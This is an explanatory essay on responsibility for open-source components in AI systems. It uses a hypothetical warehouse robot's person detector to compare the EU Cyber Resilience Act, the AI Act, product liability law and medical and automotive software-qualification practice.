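# Who should answer for the safety of open-source components in AI systems

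## The open components in an AI system and what it means to assure them

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and share under a licence, usually without paying. Companies that make AI systems rely on it heavily. They write some of their code themselves and take the rest from foundations, universities, public bodies, other companies and individual volunteers. These sources also provide images or text for training and tools for measuring the result. A component is any library, dataset or evaluation tool that is published for anyone to use and that another party builds into its AI system or uses to make it. Most components come with no promise that they work. If the finished system can injure people, someone still has to make sure its components work, and it is not obvious who should do this.

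The releaser of a component is the person or organisation that publishes it and decides what goes into it. A maintainer, paid or unpaid, reviews changes and controls releases. In a small project, one person may be both releaser and maintainer. Package hosts store and distribute components. PyPI hosts libraries for the Python programming language, and Hugging Face hosts models and datasets. The manufacturer is the company that puts a product, including its components, on the market under its own name. Upstream means towards whoever makes a component, and downstream means towards whoever uses it.

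### A robot that must stop for people

Suppose a company sells a warehouse robot that carries goods along aisles where people also walk. A camera feeds a detection model, a program trained on labelled pictures to mark people in an image. The robot brakes when the model marks someone in its path. The company made the model with five open components: a training framework that a foundation hosts, a serving library from a start-up, a file parser that one volunteer maintains, a university's image dataset and an evaluation tool from a public institute.

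The company is hypothetical, but similar machines exist. Dobler's *Jungheinrich KI-Stapler* (2026) describes forklifts that recognise pedestrians by camera, with sales starting in the third quarter of 2026. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* is a prototype that slows a robot arm when a camera detects a person nearby and stops it when the person comes closer. Its developers added conventional motion detection because false detections could cause accidents.

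Many robots do not rely on a model to stop. MiR's *General safety precautions*, written for a mobile robot, names the laser scanners as the only safety-rated sensors. The scanners cover a single plane, and only cameras and proximity sensors can detect an obstacle at any other height. Michael Bearman argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) that the layer that stops a robot should be independent of its AI. The example is therefore most realistic where the camera has to detect what the scanner misses, such as a worker leaning into the aisle above the scanner's plane.

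The **training framework** does the arithmetic of learning. It compares the model's guesses with the labels, calculates how to change the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. If the arithmetic is wrong, the model can end up worse at finding people without anything crashing. PyTorch, a widely used framework, includes a compiler that translates models into faster code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the translated model gives wrong outputs with no warning. These made up 57 of the 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high-priority between April 2024 and April 2025, though that share doesn't measure how likely a user is to meet such a bug. Five existing testing methods together caught only about a third of the bugs in the paper's benchmark.

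The **serving library** runs the finished model on the robot and returns a box and a confidence score for each person in each frame. A fault in the library can produce wrong results even when the model is sound. The best-documented cases come from language models. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected 929 bugs from five widely used serving libraries. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later fault that cut a language model's accuracy on a standard benchmark by nearly 30% with no error message. Developers spent months misdiagnosing it.

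*SysNoise* (2023) trained models under one set of software choices and ran them under others that are common in deployment. When all the mismatches were combined, one standard object detector fell from 37.4 to 26.7 points of mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding and locating objects. The mismatches were differences in choices such as how to round a coordinate or enlarge an image, so accuracy fell without any bug in the software.

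The **file parser** turns files into data that a program can use, for example by turning a compressed picture into pixels or a saved model into weights. Small differences in picture decoding do little harm to detectors. In the *SysNoise* tests, switching decoders changed detection scores by about 0.02 points, while switching the resizing method lowered them by up to about 3. A maliciously crafted file is more dangerous because some formats allow a file to carry instructions as well as data, and an unsafe parser will run them. An attacker's code could tamper with the model on the company's training computers or disable the detector on the robot.

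The **dataset** limits what the model can learn to find. The Technical University of Munich's *We have just released the first scene understanding dataset for logistics* introduces LOCO, a warehouse dataset of about 38,000 images, of which 5,097 are labelled, according to Savas and Hinckeldeyn (2022). The labels cover forklifts, pallet trucks, pallets, small load carriers and stillages (a kind of storage crate), but not people. That isn't a fault in LOCO, because it was built for recognising logistics equipment. But a detector trained on it alone would have no category for a worker, and any worker in the pictures would count as background. A dataset that does label people can still have a narrower gap, for instance if everyone in it is standing up.

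The **evaluation tool** runs the model on test pictures and reports results such as the share of people the model missed. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how companies use such scores as release gates, so that a model ships only if its score meets a threshold. If the tool skips every picture in which the model found nothing, it also skips the pictures in which the model missed everyone, and a dangerous model can pass.

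### Security flaws, functional defects and false test results

A security flaw is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, like the parser that runs instructions hidden in a file. It does no harm until somebody uses it. A functional defect gives wrong results in ordinary use, without an attacker. Some functional defects crash the program, which draws attention. Others are silent bugs, which *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) defines as bugs that cause incorrect behaviour without a crash or an error. A false test result is a wrong score for a model. It affects people when it leads the company to ship a robot that it would otherwise have held back. The cause may be a functional defect in the evaluation tool, but a bad choice of test pictures may also produce a wrong score even when all the code works properly.

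Public tracking of defects concentrates on security. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and a defect that only makes a detector worse would not normally get one. Most security problems are not in the catalogue either. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions in AI projects on Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub. Only 320 of them had a link to a CVE. These figures overstate the gap, because the researchers counted crashes from incompatible software as security issues, and about 13% of the posts they checked by hand did not concern security. Still, a company that watches only the CVE catalogue will miss many problems.

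### The size of the stack

A real system contains far more than five components, because components need other components. A component included only because another needs it is an indirect dependency. Cesarano and Monperrus measured the scale of this by assembling a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. Together, the projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those and everything they need in turn gives 11,508 packages. The whole stack comes to about 392 million lines of code, of which some 83 million belong to the 48 projects. The other 309 million, nearly four times as many, come from dependencies.

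The researchers chose the stack in three steps. They listed the jobs an AI system needs done, from collecting data to serving a model, and had a large language model propose open-source projects for each, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. Then they checked that every job had at least one project and pinned each project to a released version.

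The figures describe a stack that fills every role, including some that only language-model products need, so our robot would probably contain less. But the count for the stack itself is too low, because the researchers did not trace the indirect dependencies of parts written in C and C++ and left out components such as graphics drivers. A manufacturer can list its own product's components in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable inventory.

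### Why a model is harder to check than code

An engineer can read the robot's braking code and see that it stops the wheels when a person is less than two metres away. The detection model's behaviour, however, is encoded in a very large set of weights, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can infer from inspection alone what such a model will do. An SBOM can record that the model is in the product, but it can't show whether the model recognises someone crouching.

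Rebuilding does not help much either. If ordinary software has a reproducible build, an outsider can detect tampering by compiling the published source code and comparing the result, bit for bit, with the program on offer. But training a model twice gives different weights even when nobody has tampered with anything. One reason is rounding. Computers store decimals to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In a common number format, adding 1 to ten quadrillion and then subtracting ten quadrillion gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Graphics processors do not always add in the same order, and the tiny differences build up over millions of training steps.

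A matching fingerprint of the model file therefore proves that the file is the one its releaser published, but not how the releaser made it. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking the repeatable steps, such as preparing the data and converting files, in the ordinary way, and keeping a trustworthy record of how the training step ran. That would narrow the problem, but it would not show whether the model finds people. The company can learn that only by running the model on pictures and scoring the answers, so much depends on the dataset and the evaluation tool.

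### What "as is" means

Open-source licences almost always provide the software "as is". *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a lawyer's commentary on a very widely used licence, explains what that phrase removes under American law. Sales law in nearly every US state adds certain promises to a sale unless the parties opt out. One is merchantability, a promise of at least average quality and fitness for ordinary use. Another is fitness for a particular purpose, which applies when the seller knows that the buyer is relying on them for that purpose. The licence disclaims both, along with any promise that the software infringes nobody else's rights. Under a further clause, users can claim nothing from the authors, either in contract or in tort, the general law on wrongfully harming others. DeVault (2021), in *Provided "as is", without warranty of any kind*, notes that the BSD, GPL, Apache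 and Mozilla licences have similar clauses.

If the volunteer's parser misreads a file, the licence gives the robot company no right to a repair or to damages. But courts read such disclaimers narrowly, and this one protects the author only against people who took the software under the licence. A warehouse worker hit by the robot is not one of them, so whether the worker has a claim, and against whom, depends on injury and product law.

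Public institutes use similar terms. In its *Copyrights & Disclaimers*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives no warranty that its software's results are correct or that anyone will fix defects. It also says the software is not intended for situations "where a failure could cause risk of injury or damage to property". A company that relied on a tool released on those terms to decide whether a robot was safe to sell would arguably be ignoring the publisher's warning.

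### Checking, fixing, reporting and paying

"Responsibility" for a component can mean at least four things, and debates about it often fail to distinguish them. Suppose an update to the serving library makes the robot miss people at the edge of the picture.

Checking means running the new version on suitable pictures and recording the result. This takes some knowledge of how the robot uses the library, and examining the model alone may not be enough. *torchtest2* (2026) reviewed 18 known silent training errors and found 15 that its model-testing tool could not detect, in places such as the data loading or the framework. The checks that a manufacturer must make on a component, before and after building it in, are called due diligence.

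Fixing means changing the code. The licence allows the robot company to repair its own copy, but only the library's maintainers can put the repair into the official release that everyone else downloads. Reporting means telling the people who can act, such as the maintainers, other users or an authority. Someone who doesn't know how to repair a flaw can still report it, but a report does not guarantee a repair. In the sample that Nguyen and colleagues read closely, security problems with data came up 77 times and the main remedies for them 6 times.

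Liability is an obligation to pay, either to compensate the injured worker or as a penalty for breaking a rule. Meeting it requires money or insurance rather than skill. An assurance duty is an obligation to check a component, document the result and deal with defects found later. A law can impose either without the other, and it can split the assurance duty between several parties.

There are four candidates to carry these duties:

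- The manufacturer, here the robot company, could answer for every component in what it sells.
- The foundation that hosts a component, or the package host that distributes it, could take on limited duties for what passes through its hands; the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security rules for software and connected products, calls some such bodies stewards, meaning legal persons other than manufacturers that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use.
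- The releaser, whether a start-up, a university or a single volunteer, could answer for what it publishes.
- A funder acting for everyone, such as a government or a fund that companies pay into, could pay for checks and repairs that all users share.

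## How the law divides the duty

EU law puts most of the duty on the manufacturer, a small part on foundations and similar bodies, and none on a volunteer who gives software away. The main statute, the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and are supplied commercially on the EU market. The Act covers the warehouse robot, but whether it covers a component depends on who publishes the component and how they earn money from it.

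Under the Act, a releaser who supplies an open-source component commercially is its manufacturer and owes the full set of duties. An organisation that doesn't supply the component commercially, but supports it over time for commercial use, is its steward and owes a few duties. Any other releaser owes none. These roles are decided separately for each component, so one company can be the manufacturer of one library and the steward of another.

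The Act came into force in December 2024 but applies in stages. Manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. Nearly everything else, including the duty to check components, applies from 11 December 2027.

### What a manufacturer owes

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence on third-party components so that these do not compromise the product's security. The duty extends to free components that nobody has ever sold. How much checking is enough depends on the risk. Recital 34, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, lists four possible checks, of which a manufacturer should consider one or more:

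- looking for the CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that its product meets EU rules
- looking at the component's history of security updates
- searching public databases of vulnerabilities
- running additional security tests.

The volunteer's parser has no CE marking, so the robot company would rely on the other three checks. It could look at when the volunteer last fixed a flaw, search the CVE catalogue, and test the parser with malformed images. These checks make sense for a parser but would be less useful for the serving library, which can have no known security flaws and still draw its boxes in the wrong place.

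If the company finds a vulnerability in a component, Article 13(6) obliges it to tell the component's maintainer and to address the vulnerability in its own product. It must also share any fix it has written. Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* reports that companies may use established disclosure channels for this, after the industry group objected to a prescribed format.

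The volunteer does not have to accept the fix, or even reply. The company must still handle vulnerabilities in the whole product, including its components, for a support period that is normally at least five years. If the volunteer stops maintaining the parser in the second year, the company has to repair its own copy. The company must also draw up an SBOM, but the Act only requires this to list the top-level dependencies, so an SBOM that met the legal minimum could omit many of the indirect ones.

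Companies are still working out what due diligence means in practice. In November, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) described a workshop in Prague where participants asked what a manufacturer should do about a project with a single maintainer, or when it uses an old version of a well-maintained component. They also discussed manufacturers that hold back fixes for fear of revealing which components they use, a practice that will be hard to reconcile with Article 13(6). Official help is incomplete. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026) noted in September that the EU had not published a harmonised standard, which companies could follow to be presumed compliant with the Act, or set up the voluntary scheme that the Act allows for attesting the security of open-source components.

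Article 14, the part that already applies, requires a manufacturer to report a vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, or a severe security incident, to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification. The duty covers products already on the market and continues after their support period ends. It also covers a flaw that came from someone else's component, if attackers can exploit it in the manufacturer's product.

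The CRA's duties take effect in stages. If criminals exploit the volunteer's parser to disable robots today, the robot company must warn the authorities within a day. But the CRA won't oblige the company to tell the volunteer until December 2027, when Article 13(6) starts to apply.

Under Article 64, a manufacturer that breaches the essential security requirements or the duties in Articles 13 and 14 can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €10 million or 2% for most other breaches, and €5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. Authorities cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. Article 64 is not among the provisions that apply early, so on the Act's wording even the fines for failing to report start only in December 2027.

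### What a steward owes

A steward's first duty is to have a cybersecurity policy and document it so that others can verify it. The policy must encourage secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting, according to Springlex's *Obligations of open-source software stewards*, a copy of Article 24. A steward must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market and give them its documentation on request.

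Reporting duties depend on what sort of help the steward gives. The European Commission distinguished three levels in the draft guidance that it put out for consultation in March 2026:

- A foundation that only manages a project's brand, events or donations has no mandatory reports to make. If it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, it should pass this on to the maintainers.
- A foundation that runs the project's servers or code repositories must report severe incidents that affect the security of the software.
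- A foundation that also supplies engineers, for example to review code or manage releases, must report actively exploited vulnerabilities that it becomes aware of.

The foundation behind the robot's training framework could be at any of these levels. All of Article 24 applies from December 2027, so its reporting duties start later than those for manufacturers.

Authorities can order a steward to correct a breach, but Article 64 exempts stewards from all fines. In return, a steward may not put the CE marking on the software. The robot company therefore can't treat a foundation's involvement as proof that a component meets the Act's requirements, and has to make its own checks.

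heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that most projects don't have a steward, according to the ORC working group, which has published a whitepaper on the role. It is also unclear exactly which organisations count as stewards. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to state that organisations giving only incidental support are not stewards, but the final guidance includes no such statement.

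### When a free project becomes a commercial one

Duties under the Act depend on whether someone is supplying the software commercially. The Act leaves much of that to interpretation, so the Commission published guidance on 27 July 2026 (C(2026) 5252). The Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* describes 67 practical examples and says that the guidance is non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that national authorities will treat the Commission's reading as their reference point. The March draft of the guidance gives the reasoning and examples in full, and the law firm Orrick's summary of the final version, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), reports the same main rules.

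Under the guidance, the person or organisation responsible for a project is the one that publishes the software and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. Contributing code without controlling these things does not make someone responsible, and the draft adds that permission to change the code directly is not enough by itself. An engineer at the robot company could therefore send fixes to the volunteer for years without making the company responsible for the parser as a published project, though the company would still answer for the copy in its robot.

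Charging for the software, or for some of its features, makes the releaser a manufacturer. Earning money through software that is free to download can also do so. The draft's example is a publisher that gives away a VPN app, which routes a user's internet traffic through other servers, and sells access to additional servers. Requiring users to hand over personal data for advertising also makes the releaser a manufacturer.

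**Paid support** is commercial only if people must buy it to get the software. If anyone can download a tool and its publisher separately sells optional training or consultancy, the tool is not on the market. A paid edition that includes technical help is on the market. The draft makes an exception for individuals, who may bundle support with access to the software as long as the price only recovers their costs, which can include reasonable living expenses.

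**Donations** do not normally make a project commercial. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if the donations exceed the costs. The exception is a donation that works as a price. In one of the draft's examples, a publisher shares its source code with everyone but reserves ready-to-run versions and guaranteed security fixes for donors, and that software counts as being on the market. The Commission's reading is more generous than the Act's recital 15, which lists "accepting donations exceeding the costs" among possible signs of commercial activity. The two texts can be reconciled, because recital 15 also says that accepting donations without intending to profit is not commercial, but a maintainer with large donations is relying on an interpretation that a court need not follow.

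It does not matter who financed the work. If a manufacturer pays an individual to add a feature to a free library, neither of them puts the library on the market by doing so. Software also does not count as commercial if its publisher is a non-profit that must spend all its surplus on non-profit aims, even when the software earns money. The draft mentions a browser that earns income from search-engine partnerships.

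Many companies publish a free edition next to a paid one, often with almost the same code. The guidance treats the two as separate products. The company is the manufacturer of the paid edition, but only the steward of the free one, because the free edition falls outside the market. An individual who publishes both is also the manufacturer of the paid edition but has no duties for the free one, because the Act lets individuals be manufacturers but requires a steward to be a legal person, such as a company, university or foundation.

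The rule spares volunteers, but it makes duties depend on legal form as well as on what someone does. For example, the parser's author might set up a one-person company to receive sponsorship and publish the parser through it. The company may then be a steward if it supports the parser over time for commercial users, even though the code and the work are the same.

Package hosts mostly have no obligations under the law. Under Recital 20, hosting software on an open repository does not in itself put it on the market. The draft gives the example of a developer who publishes a free library on a public repository. Neither the developer nor the repository has any obligations, but the manufacturer that downloads the library must exercise due diligence.

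### What the CRA leaves out

The Act, which is about cybersecurity, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so a silent bug does not normally count. Articles 13(5), 13(6) and 14 would not require the company to look for such a bug, tell the maintainer about it or report it to the authorities.

Software that runs remotely is also generally outside the CRA. Lewis Silkin quotes the final guidance as saying that software is not a product under the CRA merely because a user accesses it remotely. If a start-up offered person detection as a web service and sold no product that depended on it, the CRA would not apply to the service. But if the robot company ran its own detection software in a data centre and the robot could not work without it, the software would count as part of the robot. The EU's NIS2 directive has separate security rules for cloud services, and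 the Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the guidance does not resolve the overlap between the two laws.

Some products have their own security rules. The CRA does not apply to medical devices covered by the EU's medical device regulations. For vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, those rules apply instead of the CRA's essential requirements and conformity assessments, and certified aviation products have a similar exemption. The same parser could therefore come under the CRA in a warehouse robot and under medical device law in a hospital scanner.

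The Cyber Resilience Act probably does not cover datasets as components. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software* quotes the Act's definition of software as the part of an electronic information system "which consists of computer code". Labelled pictures are not computer code. Recital 17 mentions openly shared "software and data" together, but the next recital's definition of open-source software refers only to software and its source code. A script that the university publishes for loading the pictures would be software.

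A dataset can still affect the robot's security. For example, an attacker could add mislabelled pictures to it so that the detector ignores anyone in a certain jacket. The robot company should consider that possibility in its risk assessment because it has a duty to make a secure robot, but the university would owe nothing.

The evaluation tool is software, but the company only uses it in-house. Article 13(5) applies when a manufacturer integrates a component into a product, and nobody builds the evaluation tool into the robot. According to Orrick, the guidance on remote processing similarly excludes internal systems, such as the automated pipelines that build and test a company's code, from the product. By this reasoning, the training framework is also outside the due diligence duty if it runs only on the company's training computers. This is an inference from the wording, and no court has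 tested it because Article 13 does not apply yet. If the inference is right, the CRA's due diligence duty covers only two of the robot's five components, the serving library and the parser.

### The AI Act and whether the model works

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with several of these omissions. For a high-risk system, Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Both duties fall on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever puts the system on the market under their own name. Here, the provider is the robot company.

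A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body must assess. A detector whose failure could injure a worker might qualify. Industrial machinery has its own EU safety law, so the robot may meet some of these requirements through that law instead.

Under Article 25(4), a provider and anyone who supplies it with tools or components must agree in writing what information and technical help the provider will get. The article exempts those who make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless what they release is a general-purpose AI model. Recital 89 states that such developers should not have to meet duties towards the companies that use their work, though it encourages them to publish documentation such as model cards and data sheets. The university therefore has no duty to help the robot company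 find out whether the university's pictures are representative, even though the company must know this.

This exemption is wider than the CRA's because the AI Act's idea of open source includes data. Interoperable Europe, an EU service for public administrations, quotes the phrase "software and data, including models" from recital 102. The exemption is also narrower, because under recital 103 a developer who earns money from a component loses it, and selling technical support for the component can count as earning money. A start-up that gives away its serving library and sells optional support could therefore avoid being a manufacturer under the CRA and still have to make a written agreement under the AI Act.

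A separate exemption, in Article 2(12), covers complete AI systems under open-source licences. It does not apply to high-risk systems, so the robot company couldn't avoid its duties by publishing its software. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Who pays the injured worker

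The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets an injured worker claim compensation, which neither the CRA nor the AI Act does. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, so the worker has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the worker shows that whatever it presumes is likely.

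The directive expressly treats software as a product, but excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer, not the software's author, is liable for defects in it. So the robot company would pay for an injury that the volunteer's parser caused. It could not use the parser's "as is" licence against the worker, since the directive doesn't allow contracts to limit an injured person's rights.

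A company that supplies a component commercially can be liable alongside the manufacturer. If the start-up sold its paid edition to the robot company and a defect in that edition caused the injury, the worker could claim from either company. A small software company may, however, agree with its customer in advance that the customer will not try to recover from it any compensation the customer pays.

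The robot company has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, but not if it simply didn't look. Unlike the CRA, this rule gives the company a financial reason to test for silent bugs.

Under the directive's recital 13, "the mere source code of software" is information and not a product. In a footnote to its March draft, the Commission concluded that a company selling source code comes under the CRA but is not liable for the code under the directive, though national injury law might still apply. This matters particularly for AI libraries because many are written in Python, which computers run from source code without a separately compiled program. It is unclear whether a Python library sold in that form is "mere source code".

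### Policy in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the CRA. The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy argued for shifting liability onto companies that sell insecure software, and said it should not fall on open-source developers whose components are used in commercial products. Congress did not enact this proposal.

Federal purchasing rules were the main substitute, and the government has since loosened them. From 2022, agencies had to get a statement from each software supplier that it followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what evidence it wants. The rules for medical devices are stricter. A manufacturer seeking approval for a connected device has to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM that includes open-source components.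 For most other products, an injured person relies on state injury and product law, and state courts may disagree on whether software is a product. The American robot company therefore has fewer checks to make before a sale, but may face a lawsuit after an accident.

### The robot, component by component

The table holds if the company sells the robot in the EU once all these rules apply, its detector is high-risk under the AI Act, and only the serving library and the parser are on the robot.

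| Component | Releaser's role under the CRA | Robot company's duty under the CRA | Effect of the other EU laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training framework, from a foundation | Steward, if the foundation gives sustained support | Probably no component check, because the framework stays on the training computers | The company must ensure that the finished model is accurate; the foundation owes it no written agreement |
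| Serving library, from a start-up | Steward for a free edition, manufacturer for a paid one | Due diligence, reporting flaws to the start-up, sharing fixes | The company is liable for injuries; the start-up can be too if it sold the edition in the robot |
| File parser, from a volunteer | None | The same as for the serving library, with no one obliged to help | Only the company is liable |
| Image dataset, from a university | Probably none for the pictures; possibly steward for accompanying code | No component check; the robot's own risk assessment should cover tampering | The company must check that the data are representative; the university need not assist |
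| Evaluation tool, from a public institute | Steward if the institute supports it over time for commercial use; otherwise none | Probably none, because the tool is not in the robot | The company must test the model properly, whatever tool it uses |

Two faults show how differently the law treats security flaws and functional defects. In the first, a researcher at the company finds that a specially made image lets an attacker take over the parser. From December 2027, the company must fix the flaw in its robots, tell the volunteer about it and share any fix it writes. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Other manufacturers that use the parser can apply the fix too if the volunteer publishes it.

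The second is the serving-library update that makes the robot miss people at the edge of the picture. The AI Act requires the company to correct its own system, and the Product Liability Directive makes it pay if someone is hurt. But none of these laws clearly requires the company to tell the start-up, even though every other robot that uses the same version may have the same fault.

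## The case for making the product's seller responsible

EU law already gives manufacturers most of the duty, and some open-source maintainers think manufacturers should have all of it. They argue that a volunteer who writes a file parser does not know that a robot depends on it, how fast the robot drives or how soon it has to detect a person. If the parser garbles one picture in ten thousand, that is a nuisance in a photo album, but in a robot the same fault may be harmless or dangerous, depending on what happens when the next picture arrives. Only the robot's manufacturer can work that out.

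The company also controls decisions that nobody upstream can make. It picked this parser over others, decided which version to ship, and could have written its own. It can also make up for a weak component without changing it, by adding a second sensor, lowering the robot's speed or making the robot stop whenever a picture is missing.

Finally, the company earns the money from selling the robot. It can add the cost of checking to the price, so that the people who benefit from the robot pay for its safety. If the law let companies skip the checks, they could undercut competitors that did them.

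### Why a gift creates no supplier

Depierre, who maintains open-source libraries, makes the case in *I am not a supplier* (2022). The phrase "software supply chain" comes from manufacturing, where a carmaker builds close relationships with the firms that sell it seats, cables and bolts, because one missing bolt can stop production. Software companies borrowed the phrase after finding that code they had never heard of could break their products. They also borrowed the idea that everyone in the chain should follow rules on how to test, release and secure their work.

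Depierre replies that volunteers are not part of a supply chain, because they put code online "as is", get nothing for it and have no relationship with the companies that take it. In Depierre's view, a company that builds a product this way is scavenging free code rather than buying from a supplier.

Depierre would happily become a supplier and work the way a company wants, for a fair price and under a different licence. Unpaid maintainers also have little time. In a later essay, *You Are All On The Hobbyists Maintainers' Turf Now*, Depierre (2024) guesses that hobbyists spend one or two hours a month on their projects and predicts that they will ignore any security scheme that needs more. If that guess is even roughly right, a legal duty on volunteers would produce very little checking.

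After considering objections to the word "supplier", including Depierre's, David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation chose "source" as the single word for wherever a component comes from. Wheeler's reason was that a lake can be a water source without being a water supplier.

Depierre's argument shows that a volunteer owes companies no service, but the volunteer may still owe them a warning about known faults, just as someone who gives away food should say if it has gone off. The argument also depends on whoever releases the software getting nothing in return, which is true of the parser's author but not of a start-up that gives away a serving library to attract customers for its paid edition.

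### How safety engineers qualify software they did not write

Medical device makers have long been responsible for the safety of products that contain other companies' software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first issued guidance on ready-made software in 1999. The current version, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), says that a manufacturer who uses such software generally gives up control over its development but remains responsible for the safety of the device.

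IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls code like this "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the term covers generally available software that wasn't developed for the device, as well as older software without adequate development records. Almost any open-source library fits this definition. A manufacturer may use SOUP but has to treat it like the rest of its own software.

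The standard doesn't cover warehouse robots, but its steps are easy to apply to the parser. Suppose the parser decodes the camera's images for the detector.

1. The company assigns its software a safety class from A to C. Class C is for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury, as *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* explains. A component inherits the class of the software around it. The parser feeds the detector that brakes the robot, so it is in Class C.

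2. The company records the parser's name, author and exact version. The template in Eidel (2022), in *SOUP List (Software of Unknown Provenance)*, is meant for the third-party libraries in a project's dependency file. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, adds that manufacturers must assess indirect dependencies too, so a compression library that the parser calls gets its own entry.

3. It writes down what the robot needs from the parser. It can ignore functions the robot doesn't use, just as a device maker need only specify the parts of an operating system that its device relies on. The company might require correct pixels for the one picture format its camera produces, within ten milliseconds, and an error signal if a picture is damaged.

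4. It writes down what the parser needs from the robot, such as memory, an operating system and particular versions of other libraries, and confirms that the robot provides them.

5. It tests the parser against those requirements. It could decode reference pictures whose pixels it already knows, feed in pictures that are cut short or corrupted, and run the parser for several days to see whether it slows down.

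6. It reads the parser's published bug list and decides whether any known bug could contribute to an injury. OpenRegulatory, which publishes templates for device makers, lists this step for Classes B and C. A bug in animated pictures would not matter here. A bug that returns the previous picture when memory runs out would, because the robot would then be steering by an out-of-date view of the aisle.

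7. It adds protection against failures that it can't rule out. For example, it could number the pictures and brake the robot if a new one does not arrive in time.

8. It fixes the version and keeps watching after the sale. The Johner Institute's list of things to watch includes customer complaints, release notes, security databases and authorities' reports of problems in other manufacturers' devices. If a serious bug turns up, the company can update or replace the parser, switch off the function that uses it or tell customers to stop using the robot.

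The volunteer doesn't have to do anything for this to work, although a public bug list helps. The volunteer also couldn't have set the ten-millisecond limit, which comes from the robot's speed and braking distance. The claim that the seller is best placed to check a component is convincing for small, testable ones like the parser.

The FDA's guidance covers many of the same points but goes further in places. A device should ideally check at start-up that it has the right version of every component and, if not, warn the operator and shut down to a safe state. According to the Johner Institute, the FDA also expects manufacturers to validate the tools they use to design, build and test a device's software. A similar rule for robots would cover the training framework and the evaluation tool, which the CRA's due diligence duty probably does not.

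For devices that could kill or seriously injure someone, the FDA asks for evidence that the component's developers used suitable methods and that someone will keep maintaining it. The manufacturer may be unable to produce this evidence alone, and a volunteer developer may have no such records. The Johner Institute thinks many ready-made components can't meet this requirement, but it reads the guidance as letting manufacturers justify using them through other risk-control measures. For the robot, that would mean relying on the numbered pictures and the emergency brake instead of records from the volunteer.

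### Doubtful and complex components in cars

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which covers the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles and includes a procedure for qualifying existing software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024) supplements it for software that wasn't developed to the standard, and gives manufacturers a way to decide which components need the most attention.

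Under the final draft of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the manufacturer analyses how each existing component affects the vehicle's software. Some components can then go through the ordinary qualification procedure, but for those in "Class II" the manufacturer must also evaluate whether the component is suitable and verify how the vehicle uses it. The classification depends on how much is known about the component's development and how complex it is. A component is more likely to contain faults if little is known about how it was developed, and complexity makes those faults harder to find.

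The robot's parser would score badly on doubt because one volunteer wrote it and kept no development records. The company could do more about complexity. Under the draft, a manufacturer must either keep functions the vehicle doesn't use from interfering with safety or leave them out when it builds the software. If the parser reads a dozen picture formats and the camera produces one, the company can remove the code for the other eleven and have much less to assess. It would have to repeat the assessment after each update, since any conclusion holds only for a specific version and configuration.

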